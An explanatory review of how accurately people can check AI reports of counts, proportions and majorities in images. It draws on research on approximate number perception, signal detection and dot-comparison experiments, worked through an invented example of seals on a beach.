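# How well people can check AI reports of counts, proportions and majorities in images

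## What there is to check when an AI reports a quantity in an image

Automated counting uses software to report how many objects an image contains, what share of them has some property, or which kind is in the majority. Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Object Counting Across Modalities*, survey its use on crowds, road traffic, crops and microscope slides. Such a report from an AI is a quantity claim, and the person who decides whether it is right is the checker. Researchers have seldom measured how well checkers judge these claims. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as estimating the number of dots on a screen, and applies to checking an AI only by inference.

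In an invented example, an aerial photograph shows 100 seals on a beach, 55 dark and 45 pale. An AI reports, "100 seals, 55% of them dark, so most are dark." The report contains a count (100 seals), a proportion (55% dark) and a majority (most are dark), all of which are correct.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Different mistakes by the AI, made on the same photograph, would damage different parts of the report.

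| Mistake by the AI | Count | Dark share | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 55% | dark |
| Misses 11 dark and 9 pale seals | 80 (wrong) | 55% | dark |
| Labels 20 pale seals as dark | 100 | 75% (wrong) | dark |
| Labels 6 dark seals as pale | 100 | 49% (wrong) | pale (wrong) |
| Misses 11 dark seals | 89 (wrong) | 49% (wrong) | pale (wrong) |
| Misses 7 dark seals and takes 7 dark rocks for seals | 100 | 55% | dark |

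An AI that overlooks a fifth of the seals can still be right about the majority if it overlooks dark and pale seals about equally. But an AI that counts the seals perfectly can get the majority wrong by labelling six dark seals as pale, because dark seals lead by only ten. Each dark seal labelled as pale shrinks the lead by two, since it moves from one group to the other, and each overlooked dark seal shrinks it by one. If 90 of the 100 seals were dark, the AI would have to mislabel 41 of them to change the majority. The ratio of the larger group to the smaller reflects this difference. It is about 1.2 for 55 against 45, and 9 for 90 against 10.

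The claims also differ in how much error a user can tolerate. For many purposes a count of 98 is as good as 100, and a share of 54% is as good as 55%. Someone checking a count or a proportion therefore needs to know how much error is acceptable, whereas a majority claim is either right or wrong.

In the last row of the table, the whole report is correct despite fourteen mistakes. Owusu and Sheshappanavar describe the same problem with a model that is shown ten apples and three tomatoes. It finds seven of the apples, counts the three tomatoes as apples and reports ten apples. A checker who compares only the totals would correctly pass this claim, but if the next photograph contained no tomatoes, missing three apples would make the total wrong.

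### How the AI arrives at its number

Whether a checker can find such mistakes depends partly on what the AI outputs. A detector is an AI model that marks the location of each object it finds, usually with a box. It discards doubtful and overlapping marks, then counts the rest. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text, so its count may be just a number.

A detector counts objects by marking each one, so it always leaves marks to inspect. Owusu and Sheshappanavar therefore call counting by detection "highly auditable", and warn that direct answers make errors harder to verify. Some systems for dense crowds give people less to check than a detector does, but more than a direct answer. They estimate how densely objects fill each part of the picture and add up the densities. The resulting map shows where the model found many objects, but not which objects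 it counted.

When a model marks each object it counts, a checker can sort its errors by kind. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how vision-language models count, distinguishes omissions (an object without a mark), duplicates (a second mark on the same object) and phantoms (a mark where there is no object). In one of its examples, a model places 24 marks on a photograph of 25 apples and answers 24. Every mark sits on an apple, so a checker who only goes through the marks one by one will miss the error. Finding it requires looking for unmarked apples.

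A user can also ask a vision-language model to mark the objects it counts. Jia and colleagues did this with nine models and found that the reported count equalled the number of marks in 37% to 95% of runs, depending on the model. Where the two differed, the reported count was closer to the truth in 83% of cases. In those runs, a person can learn little about the accuracy of the reported count by inspecting the marks, however carefully.

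### Three ways to check a claim

The quickest check is to look at the photograph and judge, without counting, whether the claim seems right. Psychologists distinguish two abilities behind such judgements. Subitizing is the fast and nearly error-free recognition of very small numbers of objects, usually up to about four. Researchers disagree on its exact limit; *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* cites proposals of three items and of six. For larger numbers, many psychologists propose an approximate number system, a mental capacity for estimating how many objects are present. Its estimates are imprecise, and become more so as the number grows.

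In *Aging and Visual Counting*, Li, MacKeben and colleagues (2010) showed 104 adults between one and ten dots for a fifth of a second and asked how many there were. The youngest group was almost always right for up to three dots, but right only about 20% of the time for ten. The errors were mostly scatter, since the average answer for ten dots across all ages was nine. A glance therefore tends to give a roughly correct number but not the exact one, so it is a poor test of a claim that an image shows exactly 100 seals.

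The Weber fraction expresses this noise as a share of the number, so a smaller fraction means a more precise observer. Li and colleagues recount an early experiment by Jevons, who estimated beans in a box at a glance and erred by about 12% of their number. If the same were true for seals, an observer looking at 100 of them would typically be off by about 12. An observer who estimated each colour separately would typically be off by six or seven on the dark seals and about five on the pale ones, while the true difference between the two is ten.

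Some authors use the term slightly differently, to mean the smallest difference a person can detect. Lautrey (2018), in *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, uses it this way and puts the adult limit at about 7 objects against 8. The seals, at 45 against 55, are a little easier to tell apart. A typical adult should do better than guessing but still make a fair number of mistakes, and a formula based on the ratio can predict roughly how many. People also vary a good deal. Among 14-year-olds, Lautrey reports limits from 2 against 3 to 9 against 10, so some would be able to detect the narrow seal majority and others would not. These figures come from people who looked at sets of dots or objects without seeing an AI's answer.

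A glance costs very little time. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, answers for eight or more dots came after about two seconds.

Counting every object is slower. In the same experiment, each additional dot added about 52 milliseconds to the response time of adults aged up to 60 while they were subitizing, and about 359 milliseconds once they had to count. At the slower rate, counting 100 seals would take about 36 seconds. This estimate extrapolates from displays of at most ten dots, and it is probably too low because seals lie close together, a person can lose their place and have to start again, and checking the proportion also means deciding on a colour for each animal.

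Clicking on each object keeps people from losing their place as they count. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, paid people to count objects in AI-generated pictures this way, with a numbered dot appearing at each click. A picture took under a minute, but the prompts had asked for at most 30 objects, so a beach with 100 seals would presumably take longer. The people in this study never saw an AI's count, but someone who checks an AI's count by counting from scratch is in much the same position until they compare the two figures.

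The remaining option is to examine a sample. In an item-by-item check, the checker picks some of the seals that the AI marked, decides whether each is dark or pale, and compares that label with the AI's. At an assumed three seconds per seal, checking 20 seals takes a minute, whether the beach holds 100 seals or 10,000. The checker remains uncertain about the seals outside the sample, and confirming a narrow majority takes a much larger sample than confirming a wide one.

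A sample drawn from the AI's marks can expose wrong labels and phantoms but not omissions, because an overlooked seal has no mark. To test the count, the checker has to sample patches of the photograph and count every seal inside them. Objects that lie across a patch border can be counted more than once. When Jia and colleagues had models count objects in photographs split into four overlapping tiles, the average answer on one set was 9.9 objects where the true average was 6.0, since most objects were larger than the overlap and appeared in more than one tile. People who count by patches can make the same mistake unless they first decide which patch a border seal belongs to.

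### Two ways for the checker to be wrong

A person checking a claim can make two kinds of error, accepting a wrong claim (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). If the checker accepts a wrong seal count, the error goes into the survey, whereas rejecting a correct count usually leads to a recount.

A single accuracy figure does not show whether a checker tends to accept wrong reports or reject correct ones. Suppose an AI reports on 100 photographs and ten of its reports are wrong. A checker who accepts every report decides correctly in 90 cases. So does a checker who rejects all ten wrong reports but also mistakenly rejects ten correct ones. Two separate rates distinguish these checkers, the share of wrong reports that each accepts (100% for the first, 0% for the second) and the share of correct reports that each rejects (0% for the first, about 11% for the second).

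Signal detection theory explains why the two rates can change even when a checker's skill does not. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells wrong claims from right ones, from the criterion, which is how much doubt the person needs before rejecting a claim. If a supervisor tells checkers to be stricter, their criterion shifts, and they accept fewer wrong claims and reject more correct ones without seeing the seals any better. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a reviewer's accuracy can change for either reason and that the score alone does not show which. Their reviewers were language models, so their measurements do not carry over to people, although the distinction does.

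Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring an AI as a detection task, and lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the obstacles. For the seals, a clearer display or another half minute of viewing may raise sensitivity, which can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections, unlike an instruction to be stricter.

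### When the reference answer is itself in doubt

Researchers can call a decision a false acceptance only if they know the right answer. They score a count or label against a reference answer, called the ground truth, which in most cases is what other people found when they counted. Those people work from the same photograph as the checker. A seal pup may be hidden behind its mother, the edge of the picture may cut an animal in half, and two seals lying side by side may look like one. Colour can also mislead, since a pale seal looks darker when it is wet.

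Counts are hard to check partly because the question may not specify exactly what to count. Owusu and Sheshappanavar note that one traffic scene has different valid counts for "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars". A count of "seals" is just as ambiguous until someone decides whether to include pups and animals in the water.

In Yue and Vance's work, two people independently counted the objects in each of 1,520 generated pictures, and their counts matched exactly in 57% of cases. They agreed on 74% of pictures where the prompt had asked for two to eight objects and 52% where it had asked for 12 to 30. Some counts differed by a few objects. Others differed because one person did not recognise the objects as the named kind and answered zero where the other had found 20.

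On clean composite pictures, which the researchers had assembled from 12 to 30 objects, 64 of 66 single counts were exact, so poor counting does not explain the gap. Yue and Vance conclude that the generated crowds caused it. Image generators often produce objects that are malformed or run into each other, so ordinary photographs may well cause less disagreement. But they still cause some. Owusu and Sheshappanavar report that the point labels people place on objects become less reliable as scenes grow denser and objects hide one another.

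When counters disagree, the usual remedy is to ask more people. Yue and Vance called in a third person whenever the first two disagreed and took the middle of the three counts. But when new people repeated the whole procedure on 96 of the pictures, the final count matched the original in only 71% of them, although most differences were small. A checker who rejects a report of 100 seals because a recount gave 98 may therefore have found an error by the AI, miscounted, or applied a different rule about whether to count two animals at the water's edge.

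## How the ratio between two quantities predicts a checker's errors

Psychologists use a formula to predict how often a person who glances at two groups of objects will pick the larger one. Its only inputs are the ratio of the group sizes and the person's Weber fraction, w. The formula comes from experiments in which people compared sets of dots without AI, so applying it to people who check AI reports is an inference. That inference is most direct for a majority claim, if the checker looks at the image, decides which group seems larger, and accepts the claim when the AI named the same group.

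### From two noisy impressions to an error rate

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), in *Are there rapid feedback effects on Approximate Number System acuity?*, set out the standard model. When a person looks at n objects, their impression of the number varies from one look to the next. The model treats these impressions as a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on n, with a standard deviation of w·n. If a checker with w = 0.15 looks at the beach with 55 dark and 45 pale seals, the standard deviation is 8.25 for the dark seals and 6.75 for the pale ones.

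The checker picks whichever group seems larger. The difference between the two impressions also follows a normal distribution, with a mean equal to the true lead, n₁ − n₂, and a standard deviation of w·√(n₁² + n₂²), because the variances of two independent impressions add up. For the seals, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 10.7, so the difference falls below zero, and the checker gets the majority wrong, in about 17% of looks.

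For any two numbers, the formula is:

accuracy = 1 − ½ erfc( |n₁ − n₂| / (√2 · w · √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

Here erfc is the complementary error function, and half its value is the area under the tail of the bell curve, which is the error rate. Dietrich, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, give an equivalent form that contains only the ratio r and w:

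accuracy = Φ( (r − 1) / (w · √(r² + 1)) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula follows Weber's law, which says that the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. Judging 550 dark seals against 450 pale ones is therefore exactly as hard as judging 55 against 45. A lead of ten is obvious with 20 seals against 10 but almost invisible with 205 against 195.

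Another version of the model places the impressions on a logarithmic scale, where the noise is the same for every number. Dietrich and colleagues note that the two versions predict very similar behaviour. For w = 0.15 and a ratio of 1.25, both predict 85% correct answers. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* modelled response times as well as accuracy, and found that the version with growing noise could not fit both together. The choice of version matters little if the aim is only to predict a checker's errors.

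### How large a majority a glance can confirm

A majority share p corresponds to the ratio p/(1 − p), so the formula also gives the accuracy for any majority.

| Share of the larger group | Ratio | w = 0.10 | w = 0.15 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 2 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 99.7% | 97% | 87% |
| 55.6% | 1.25 | 94% | 85% | 73% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 92% | 83% | 71% |
| 52.4% | 1.1 | 75% | 67% | 61% |
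| 52% | 1.08 | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| 51.2% | 1.05 | 63% | 59% | 55% |

A checker with w = 0.15 is right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing when the majority is 51%, but makes almost no mistakes when it is two-thirds. To be right 95% of the time, this checker needs a majority of about 59%. A checker with w = 0.10 needs 56%, and one with w = 0.25 needs 65%.

Each error rate applies to both correct and wrong claims. If 55% of the seals are dark and w is 0.15, the checker rejects the correct claim "most are dark" 17% of the time and accepts the wrong claim "most are pale" just as often.

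The three values of w are examples, and real people differ more widely. Lindskog and colleagues report that adults often have a w between 0.1 and 0.45. A checker with a w of 0.45 would correctly identify a 60% majority only 73% of the time. *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018), a meta-analysis of more than 68 experiments, reports that the average w for young adults ranges from under 0.10 to over 0.60 across the literature. This much variation casts doubt on whether all the experiments measured the same thing. A manager who wants to predict the errors of particular checkers would do better to test them on pictures like those they will see.

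Brief practice may not improve a checker's judgement. Lindskog and colleagues gave 40 students 1,000 training trials with blue and yellow dots, and told half of them after each answer whether it was right. Neither group improved during training. The students who got feedback did slightly better from the start, which the researchers attributed to greater motivation. The experiment took about two hours, so it does not rule out gains over weeks or months.

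### Checking a stated count or share

The formula does not cover count claims, in which the checker looks at one group and compares it with a stated number. The extension below is a simplification for illustration and does not come from a published study.

Suppose the AI reports 100 seals, and the checker knows that the beach holds either 100 or 110, with equal odds. With w = 0.15, the checker's impression has a standard deviation of about 15 in both cases. An unbiased checker puts the dividing line halfway, at 105, and rejects the claim if the beach seems to hold more. The line lies a third of a standard deviation from either number, so the checker decides correctly about 63% of the time, whether the claim is right or wrong. In general:

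accuracy = Φ( relative error / 2w )

| Error in the AI's count | w = 0.10 | w = 0.15 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 93% | 84% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 84% |

These figures are probably too favourable, because a real checker rarely knows whether a wrong count would be too high or too low and has to watch for both. With w = 0.15 and the best possible dividing lines on each side, this lowers overall accuracy to about 55% for errors of 10%, 78% for errors of 30% and 93% for errors of 50%.

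Experiments also suggest that people find it harder to judge whether two numbers are equal than which is larger. Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk (2015), in *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, describe a study in which the same people did both tasks with pairs of dot sets. Participants averaged 79% correct when choosing the larger set and 60% when deciding whether the two sets had the same number of dots. Checking a stated count resembles the second task, except that the checker compares a picture with a written figure.

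*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) reports a Weber fraction of 0.55 for 20 adults who had to recognise a matching number of dots, between 4 and 30, without time to count. That value cannot be used in the formulas above because Nieder defines the fraction by the difference that people notice half the time.

When checking a stated share, a person can draw on impressions of both groups. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, a study of how people describe chances in words, models the perception of a share of red marbles this way. A person who mistakes 55 red marbles in 100 for 60 must overestimate the red marbles and underestimate the others. For the seals, with w = 0.15, this method gives the perceived share a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points when the true share is 55%, and only about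 1.5 points when it is 90%. By the same reasoning as for counts, a checker deciding whether the true share is the claimed 60% or 55% would be right a little under 70% of the time. If the true share were 55%, a claim of 75% would look wrong almost every time.

### When most claims are correct

The extension assumes that right and wrong claims are equally common. A good AI makes far fewer wrong claims than right ones, which changes how likely a rejected claim is to be wrong, even if the checker is just as good at telling the quantities apart.

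If a checker accepts 63% of correct count claims and rejects 63% of those that are wrong by 10%, most of the checker's rejections will be mistaken when few claims are wrong. In a set of 1,000 claims with 50 wrong ones, the checker rejects about 32 of the wrong claims and 37% of the 950 correct ones, or about 352. Only about 8% of the roughly 383 rejections are deserved. Wrong claims make up 5% of all the claims and 3% of those the checker accepts, but removing these errors means recounting more than a third of the images.

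A larger share of a checker's rejections are justified when the wrong counts are further off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. If the wrong counts are off by 30% and the checker is 84% accurate, about 22% of rejections are justified. With errors of 50% and an accuracy of 95%, still only half are, because the checker rejects about 48 of the 950 correct claims and about 48 of the 50 wrong ones.

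A checker who knew that only one claim in 20 was wrong could demand stronger evidence before rejecting one. If an AI reports 100 seals and the true number might be 110, the checker would make the fewest mistakes by rejecting the claim only when the image seems to show more than about 171 seals. A checker looking at 110 seals would almost never get an impression that high, so the best policy by this measure is to accept every claim without looking. When errors are rare and small, a quick look is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong claim does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

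### Counting follows a different rule

*Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, by Cordes, Gelman and colleagues, describes counting objects one by one as a series of steps, each with a small chance of skipping an object or counting it twice. Some of these mistakes cancel out, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of objects, rather than in proportion to the number as it does under Weber's law.

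In one experiment, a handful of adults pressed a key a set number of times, between 2 and 32. When they said "the" at every press so that they could not count, the spread of their totals stayed at roughly the same percentage for small and large targets. When they counted aloud, the percentage shrank as the target grew, at about the rate the square-root rule predicts. The experiment used key presses and very few people, so it supports the rule for counting in general but does not show how often people miscount objects in photographs.

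In an invented example, a person counting seals has a 1% chance of skipping each seal and a 1% chance of counting it twice. On a beach with 100 seals, the person's total would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, against 15 for an estimate made at a glance with w = 0.15. The person would get exactly 100 only about three times in ten, but would very rarely be off by ten. On a beach with 400 seals, the standard deviations would be about 2.8 for the count and 60 for the glance.

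For someone who counts, the difficulty of checking a majority claim depends on the size of the lead compared with the typical counting error, rather than on the ratio. At these error rates, someone who counted 51 dark and 49 pale seals separately would find more dark than pale in most attempts but not all, because the lead of two is not much larger than the typical error. With 510 dark and 490 pale seals, the ratio is the same but the lead of 20 is more than four times the typical error, so the counter would very rarely get the majority wrong. However, counting 1,000 seals takes longer. These estimates also assume that the counter never mistakes a dark seal for a pale one.

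### What the formula leaves out

People's impressions of number can be consistently too high or too low, although the standard model assumes they are correct on average. In *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to compare a cloud of 12 dots with a second cloud whose number varied. Normally, people matched the 12 dots with 11.9 dots. After looking at 24 dots in the same place for five seconds, they matched the 12 dots with 9.9, and after looking at 6 dots, they matched them with 12.8. A checker who has just examined a crowded photograph might therefore see too few objects in the next one, although the experiment did not test people checking an AI's count.

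Such a bias makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. If impressions ran 10% low, the checker who has to distinguish 100 seals from 110 would reject a correct claim of 100 in 16% of cases rather than 37%, but would accept that claim in 66% of cases when there were actually 110. The bias would affect majority judgements less, because shrinking both groups by the same percentage leaves their ratio unchanged.

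The size and arrangement of objects can also distort how many there seem to be. Dietrich and colleagues present an extended formula with separate terms for the objects' size, their spacing and a person's preference for one side of the screen. To use it, a researcher has to measure how strongly each of these affects a given person.

Weber's law is an approximation. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reanalysed two sets of data from people who judged 10 to 80 dots, and found that noise at a constant percentage of the number fitted both poorly. In one of their better fits, the noise falls from about 16% of the number at 10 dots to about 11% at 80. A Weber fraction measured on small displays would then predict too many errors on large ones. One possible reason is that people stop registering separate objects in dense displays and judge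 the texture instead. Weber's law also doesn't hold for groups small enough to subitize.

The formula also has no term for time. With unlimited viewing, a checker can start to count, and the square-root rule may then describe the errors better. But extra time alone does not remove the effect of the ratio. Dietrich and colleagues found that people's accuracy in comparing dots reflected the noise in their impressions of number more clearly with long or unlimited viewing than with short displays.

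Finally, the checker in the model forms an impression without knowing the AI's answer. In practice the answer is usually on the screen and may influence that impression. If the checker distinguishing 100 seals from 110 settled halfway between an independent impression and the AI's figure, and kept the dividing line at 105, false acceptances would rise from 37% to 50% and false rejections would fall to 25%.

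### Whether people perceive number or infer it

Psychologists disagree about what a numerical Weber fraction measures. On one view, people perceive number directly, much as they perceive colour. The recent paper *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* describes a "broad consensus" that humans and many animals share an approximate number system. Leibovich and colleagues argue in *From “sense of number” to “sense of magnitude”* that people may judge continuous magnitudes, such as total area or density, rather than number, and that there is no longer enough convincing evidence for a separate number sense.

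The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can make two sets of objects that differ only in number. Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk list five visual properties that tend to change with number: the area over which the set spreads, the total surface of the items, their average size, their total circumference and their density. Holding one of these constant changes another. If 20 dots have the same total surface as 10 dots, they must be smaller on average, so a person can pick the set with more dots by choosing the one with smaller dots.

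Lindskog and colleagues reanalysed an earlier training study by DeWind and Brannon and found signs that participants had learned to use dot size rather than to see number more precisely. The larger set had the smaller dots in two thirds of the trials. Participants improved overall, but their accuracy fell from 79% to 69% on trials where the larger set also had the larger dots.

Even a careful control for area may fail. *Area, not number, dominates estimates of visual quantities* discusses a proposal that people judge area by adding an object's height and width rather than multiplying them. Four 2 by 2 squares cover the same area as one 4 by 4 square, but their heights and widths add up to 16, compared with 8 for the single square. If the proposal is right, the more numerous set still appears to cover more area after researchers equalize the true areas.

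Defenders of the number sense reply that the links between number and other magnitudes do not show that one derives from the other. *Right idea, wrong magnitude system* (2017) accepts that they are closely linked but argues that infants already represent number independently of other magnitudes.

Much of the recent argument concerns adaptation, in which looking at many dots makes a later group seem to have fewer dots. Supporters of the number sense treat it as evidence that number is a basic visual property, since people adapt to colour and motion in the same way. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon challenged that evidence in *Number adaptation* (2024), proposing that the visual system filters out "old news", meaning dots that appear where earlier dots had been. This could explain why a group seems to have fewer dots after a crowded display, but not why it would seem to have more after a sparse one.

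Benedetto and colleagues tested this point. After the sparse display, the 12 dots seemed more numerous to 24 of the 30 participants, though the increase was small. Participants were slowest and least confident when the two clouds looked equal to them, rather than when the clouds had equal numbers of dots, which suggests that the display had changed what they saw and not only how they answered. All the clouds filled the same circle, so those with more dots were also denser, and the result does not by itself separate the effect of number from that of density.

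Other researchers remain divided. Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2025), in *Number adaptation: Reply*, maintain that number adaptation exists but accept that it is not fully understood. *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025) calls the criticisms well motivated but questions the explanation based on particular dots. The critics answered both replies in *Seven reasons to (still) doubt the existence of number adaptation*.

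The two views lead to the same prediction when the objects in both groups are similar in size. If 55 dark seals and 45 pale seals are equally large, the dark ones are 1.22 times as numerous and cover 1.22 times as much of the picture. The predictions differ if the dark seals are adults and the pale ones are pups. If pups are in a narrow majority but the AI reports that most of the seals are adults, a checker who perceives number has some chance of noticing the error. A checker who relies on area will see far more dark fur than pale and probably accept the claim.

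## Experiments on judging majorities and proportions by eye

Psychologists have tested how well people judge majorities by showing them coloured dots on a screen. In one series of experiments, participants had to decide whether most of the dots were a certain colour, which closely resembles checking a majority claim. No participant saw an AI's answer, so the error rates are only indirect evidence of how often people would make mistakes when checking one.

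### Deciding whether most of the dots are yellow

In *The Meaning of 'Most'* (2009), Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues showed twelve adults yellow and blue dots for a fifth of a second, too briefly to count them, and asked, "Are most of the dots yellow?" Each participant answered 360 times. Each colour had between 5 and 17 dots, and the ratio of the larger group to the smaller ranged from about 2 to about 1.11 (10 dots against 9).

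The dots appeared in four layouts. In the first, they were scattered at random. In the second, each dot of the smaller group was right beside a dot of the other colour, and the leftover dots were scattered. In the third, the dots formed two columns with the colours mixed, and in the fourth, each colour had its own column.

For each layout, the researchers worked out the Weber fraction that best fitted the answers. The percentages below are accuracies calculated from those Weber fractions with the standard formula. They include the accuracy at a ratio of 1.22, which is the ratio of the 55 dark seals to the 45 pale ones.

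| Layout | Fitted w | Ratio 2 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 1.22 | Ratio 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 0.32 | 92% | 81% | 67% | 59% |
| Scattered in pairs | 0.33 | 91% | 80% | 67% | 59% |
| Columns, colours mixed | 0.30 | 93% | 82% | 68% | 60% |
| Columns, one colour each | 0.04 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% |

Only the layout with one colour in each column raised accuracy. Both columns started at the same height, so participants could see which was longer. When there were 10 yellow dots and nine blue ones, participants said in 94% of trials that most were yellow.

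Software could give a checker a similar display by cutting the seals out of the photograph and lining them up in columns by the AI's labels. The longer column would show which label is more common, but not whether the labels are right.

### Estimating numbers or pairing dots off

The experiment used different layouts to find out how people reach their answer. A person can find a majority without using numbers by pairing each blue dot with a yellow one and seeing which colour is left over. If participants had done this, they should have been more accurate when the dots were already arranged in pairs, but their accuracy was the same as with randomly scattered dots.

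Participants had time to use the pairs. In a follow-up experiment, 24 other people saw paired displays for a fifth of a second and had to name the colour of the dots without a partner. Their Weber fraction was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the people who had to say whether most of the dots were yellow. At the ratio of the seals, these fractions correspond to 90% and 67% correct.

Careless pairing might also cause more errors when the groups are nearly equal, because using one dot twice or missing another can then change the answer. But such mistakes partly cancel out as the number of dots grows, as they do in counting. Someone who paired dots carelessly should therefore do better with 16 dots against 12 than with 8 against 6, although the ratio is the same. Participants instead did slightly worse with more dots, by about 0.4 percentage points per extra dot, though this result was just short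 of statistical significance.

Pietroski and colleagues conclude that people estimate the number of dots of each colour and compare the estimates. They acknowledge that people who looked for unpaired dots also did worse when the groups were nearly equal, and that the random displays may have been easier to pair off than intended. Arranging objects in pairs may do little to help checkers who only glance at a display, unless they are told to look for unpaired objects.

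### When there are more than two colours

If a beach has dark, pale and spotted seals, "most are dark" means that the dark seals outnumber all the others combined. In 2011, the same four researchers tested this kind of judgement by showing twelve adults dots in two to five colours for 150 milliseconds and asking whether most were blue. The number of colours made no difference to accuracy, and the fitted Weber fractions lay between 0.28 and 0.32.

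Earlier research had found that a typical adult can estimate the number of dots in about three groups from one flash, namely all the dots together and two of the colours. If participants had estimated each non-blue colour separately and added the results, they should therefore have done worse with four or five colours. The researchers concluded that people estimate the total and the number of blue dots, then subtract to get the number of non-blue dots.

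Subtraction could also explain why these Weber fractions are so high. Pietroski and colleagues expected about 0.14 for adults who say which of two groups is larger. A checker with w = 0.15 who compares the 55 dark seals directly with the 45 pale ones gets the majority wrong 17% of the time. If the checker instead estimates the whole herd and the dark seals, then subtracts to get the number of pale ones, the standard deviation of the estimated lead doubles to about 22 seals, and the error rate rises to 33%. This calculation assumes the errors in the two estimates are independent.

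Checkers might therefore make fewer mistakes if they asked "which group is larger?" instead of "are most of them dark?" The evidence is indirect, since the Weber fractions of 0.14 and 0.3 come from different experiments. Subtraction is also only one possible explanation. Pietroski and colleagues had earlier suggested that people turn their impressions into whole numbers before comparing them, which would also add noise.

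Mixed colours may matter more when a person compares two separate groups. *Number discrimination is better when color subsets reflect overall difference* (Westfall, Benitez-Carlos and Durgin, 2026) reports that people compare two mixed groups better when the group with more items overall also has more of each colour. So it may be harder to tell which of two beaches has more seals if one has more dark seals and the other has more pale ones.

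### What a checker takes "most" to mean

A checker may correctly see that 55% of the seals are dark and still reject the claim "most are dark", because "most" can suggest clearly more than half. Pietroski and colleagues found no sign that their participants read the word this way. Participants usually accepted "most" for 10 dots against 9 when the columns made the difference visible. In the other layouts, accuracy near an even split matched the formula, and it would have been lower if participants had refused to call a narrow lead "most".

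Other researchers have found that people sometimes understand "most" as significantly more than half. Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, examine whether this is part of the word's meaning or something listeners infer from context.

Linguists also disagree about whether "most of the dots are blue" is ambiguous. Kotek and colleagues argued from experiments that the sentence has two meanings, and Hunter, Lidz and colleagues replied in *On how verification tasks are related to verification procedures*. "Most" could be ambiguous when there are three groups. For example, if there are 40 dark, 35 pale and 25 spotted seals, the dark seals are the largest group but make up less than half. An AI can avoid the problem by saying "more than half" or "the largest group" instead of "most".

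### How precise people are, and how much they differ

da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words, and 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. They used Panamath, a common test in which people see blue and yellow dots and say which colour has more. The dots appeared for 0.6 seconds, with between 5 and 21 of each colour and ratios from 1.14 to 2.39.

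The Awetý speakers answered correctly 80.5% of the time and the Portuguese speakers 84.4%. Their mean Weber fractions were 0.24 and 0.19. Neither difference was statistically significant, although with so few participants the study could have missed a modest one. The ratio between the colours had a large effect on accuracy.

Precision varied far more between individuals than between the two groups. The most precise participant had a Weber fraction of 0.10 and the least precise 0.46. According to the formula, the first would get the seal majority wrong about 8% of the time and the second about 38%.

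The choice of test also affects the results. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld analysed 47 samples of young adults, whose average Weber fractions ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.22. For the seals, the lowest and highest averages correspond to error rates of 6% and 41%. Samples tested with Panamath averaged 0.18, while those whose tests controlled several visual properties at once averaged 0.29. The 0.09 average came from a test condition in which visual properties such as size agreed with the number of dots and could help people choose.

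A published Weber fraction is a poor guide to a particular checker's error rate, and even the checker's own test score may not apply to other images. In *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*, DeWind and Brannon (2016) reanalysed the answers of more than 50 people who had compared dots in two different sets of images. After adjusting for the size and spacing of the dots, the correlation between people's Weber fractions on the two sets was only 0.335, so results on one set account for about 11% of the variation between people on the other.

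A short test is not very reliable even if the images stay the same. DeWind and Brannon found a correlation of 0.47 between scores on two rounds of 60 Panamath trials, and of 0.73 between scores on two rounds of 375 trials with another set of images. A manager may need several hundred trials per person to tell which checkers are more precise.

The manager does not need to calculate Weber fractions from the results. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld found that Weber fractions correlate almost perfectly with the percentage of correct answers (0.97 on average), and they recommend comparing people by that percentage on the same test. A separate error rate for each range of ratios would be even more useful for checkers, because the overall percentage depends on how many difficult images the test contains.

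### Size, spread and the kind of difference

The size of objects can affect how accurately people judge which of two groups has more. Lee and Cho (2019), in *Visuo-spatial (but not verbal) executive working memory capacity modulates susceptibility*, showed 42 students two groups of dots side by side for a second and asked which group had more. Each group had between 12 and 40 dots, and the two groups were spread over areas of the same size. Students were right 81% of the time when the more numerous group had much smaller dots, but only 62% of the time when it had much bigger dots.

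If people simply chose the group that covered more area, they would have done best when the more numerous group had the bigger dots. They did not, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view that people judge area instead of number. The result does not separate the effects of dot size and density, because bigger dots also filled more of the space.

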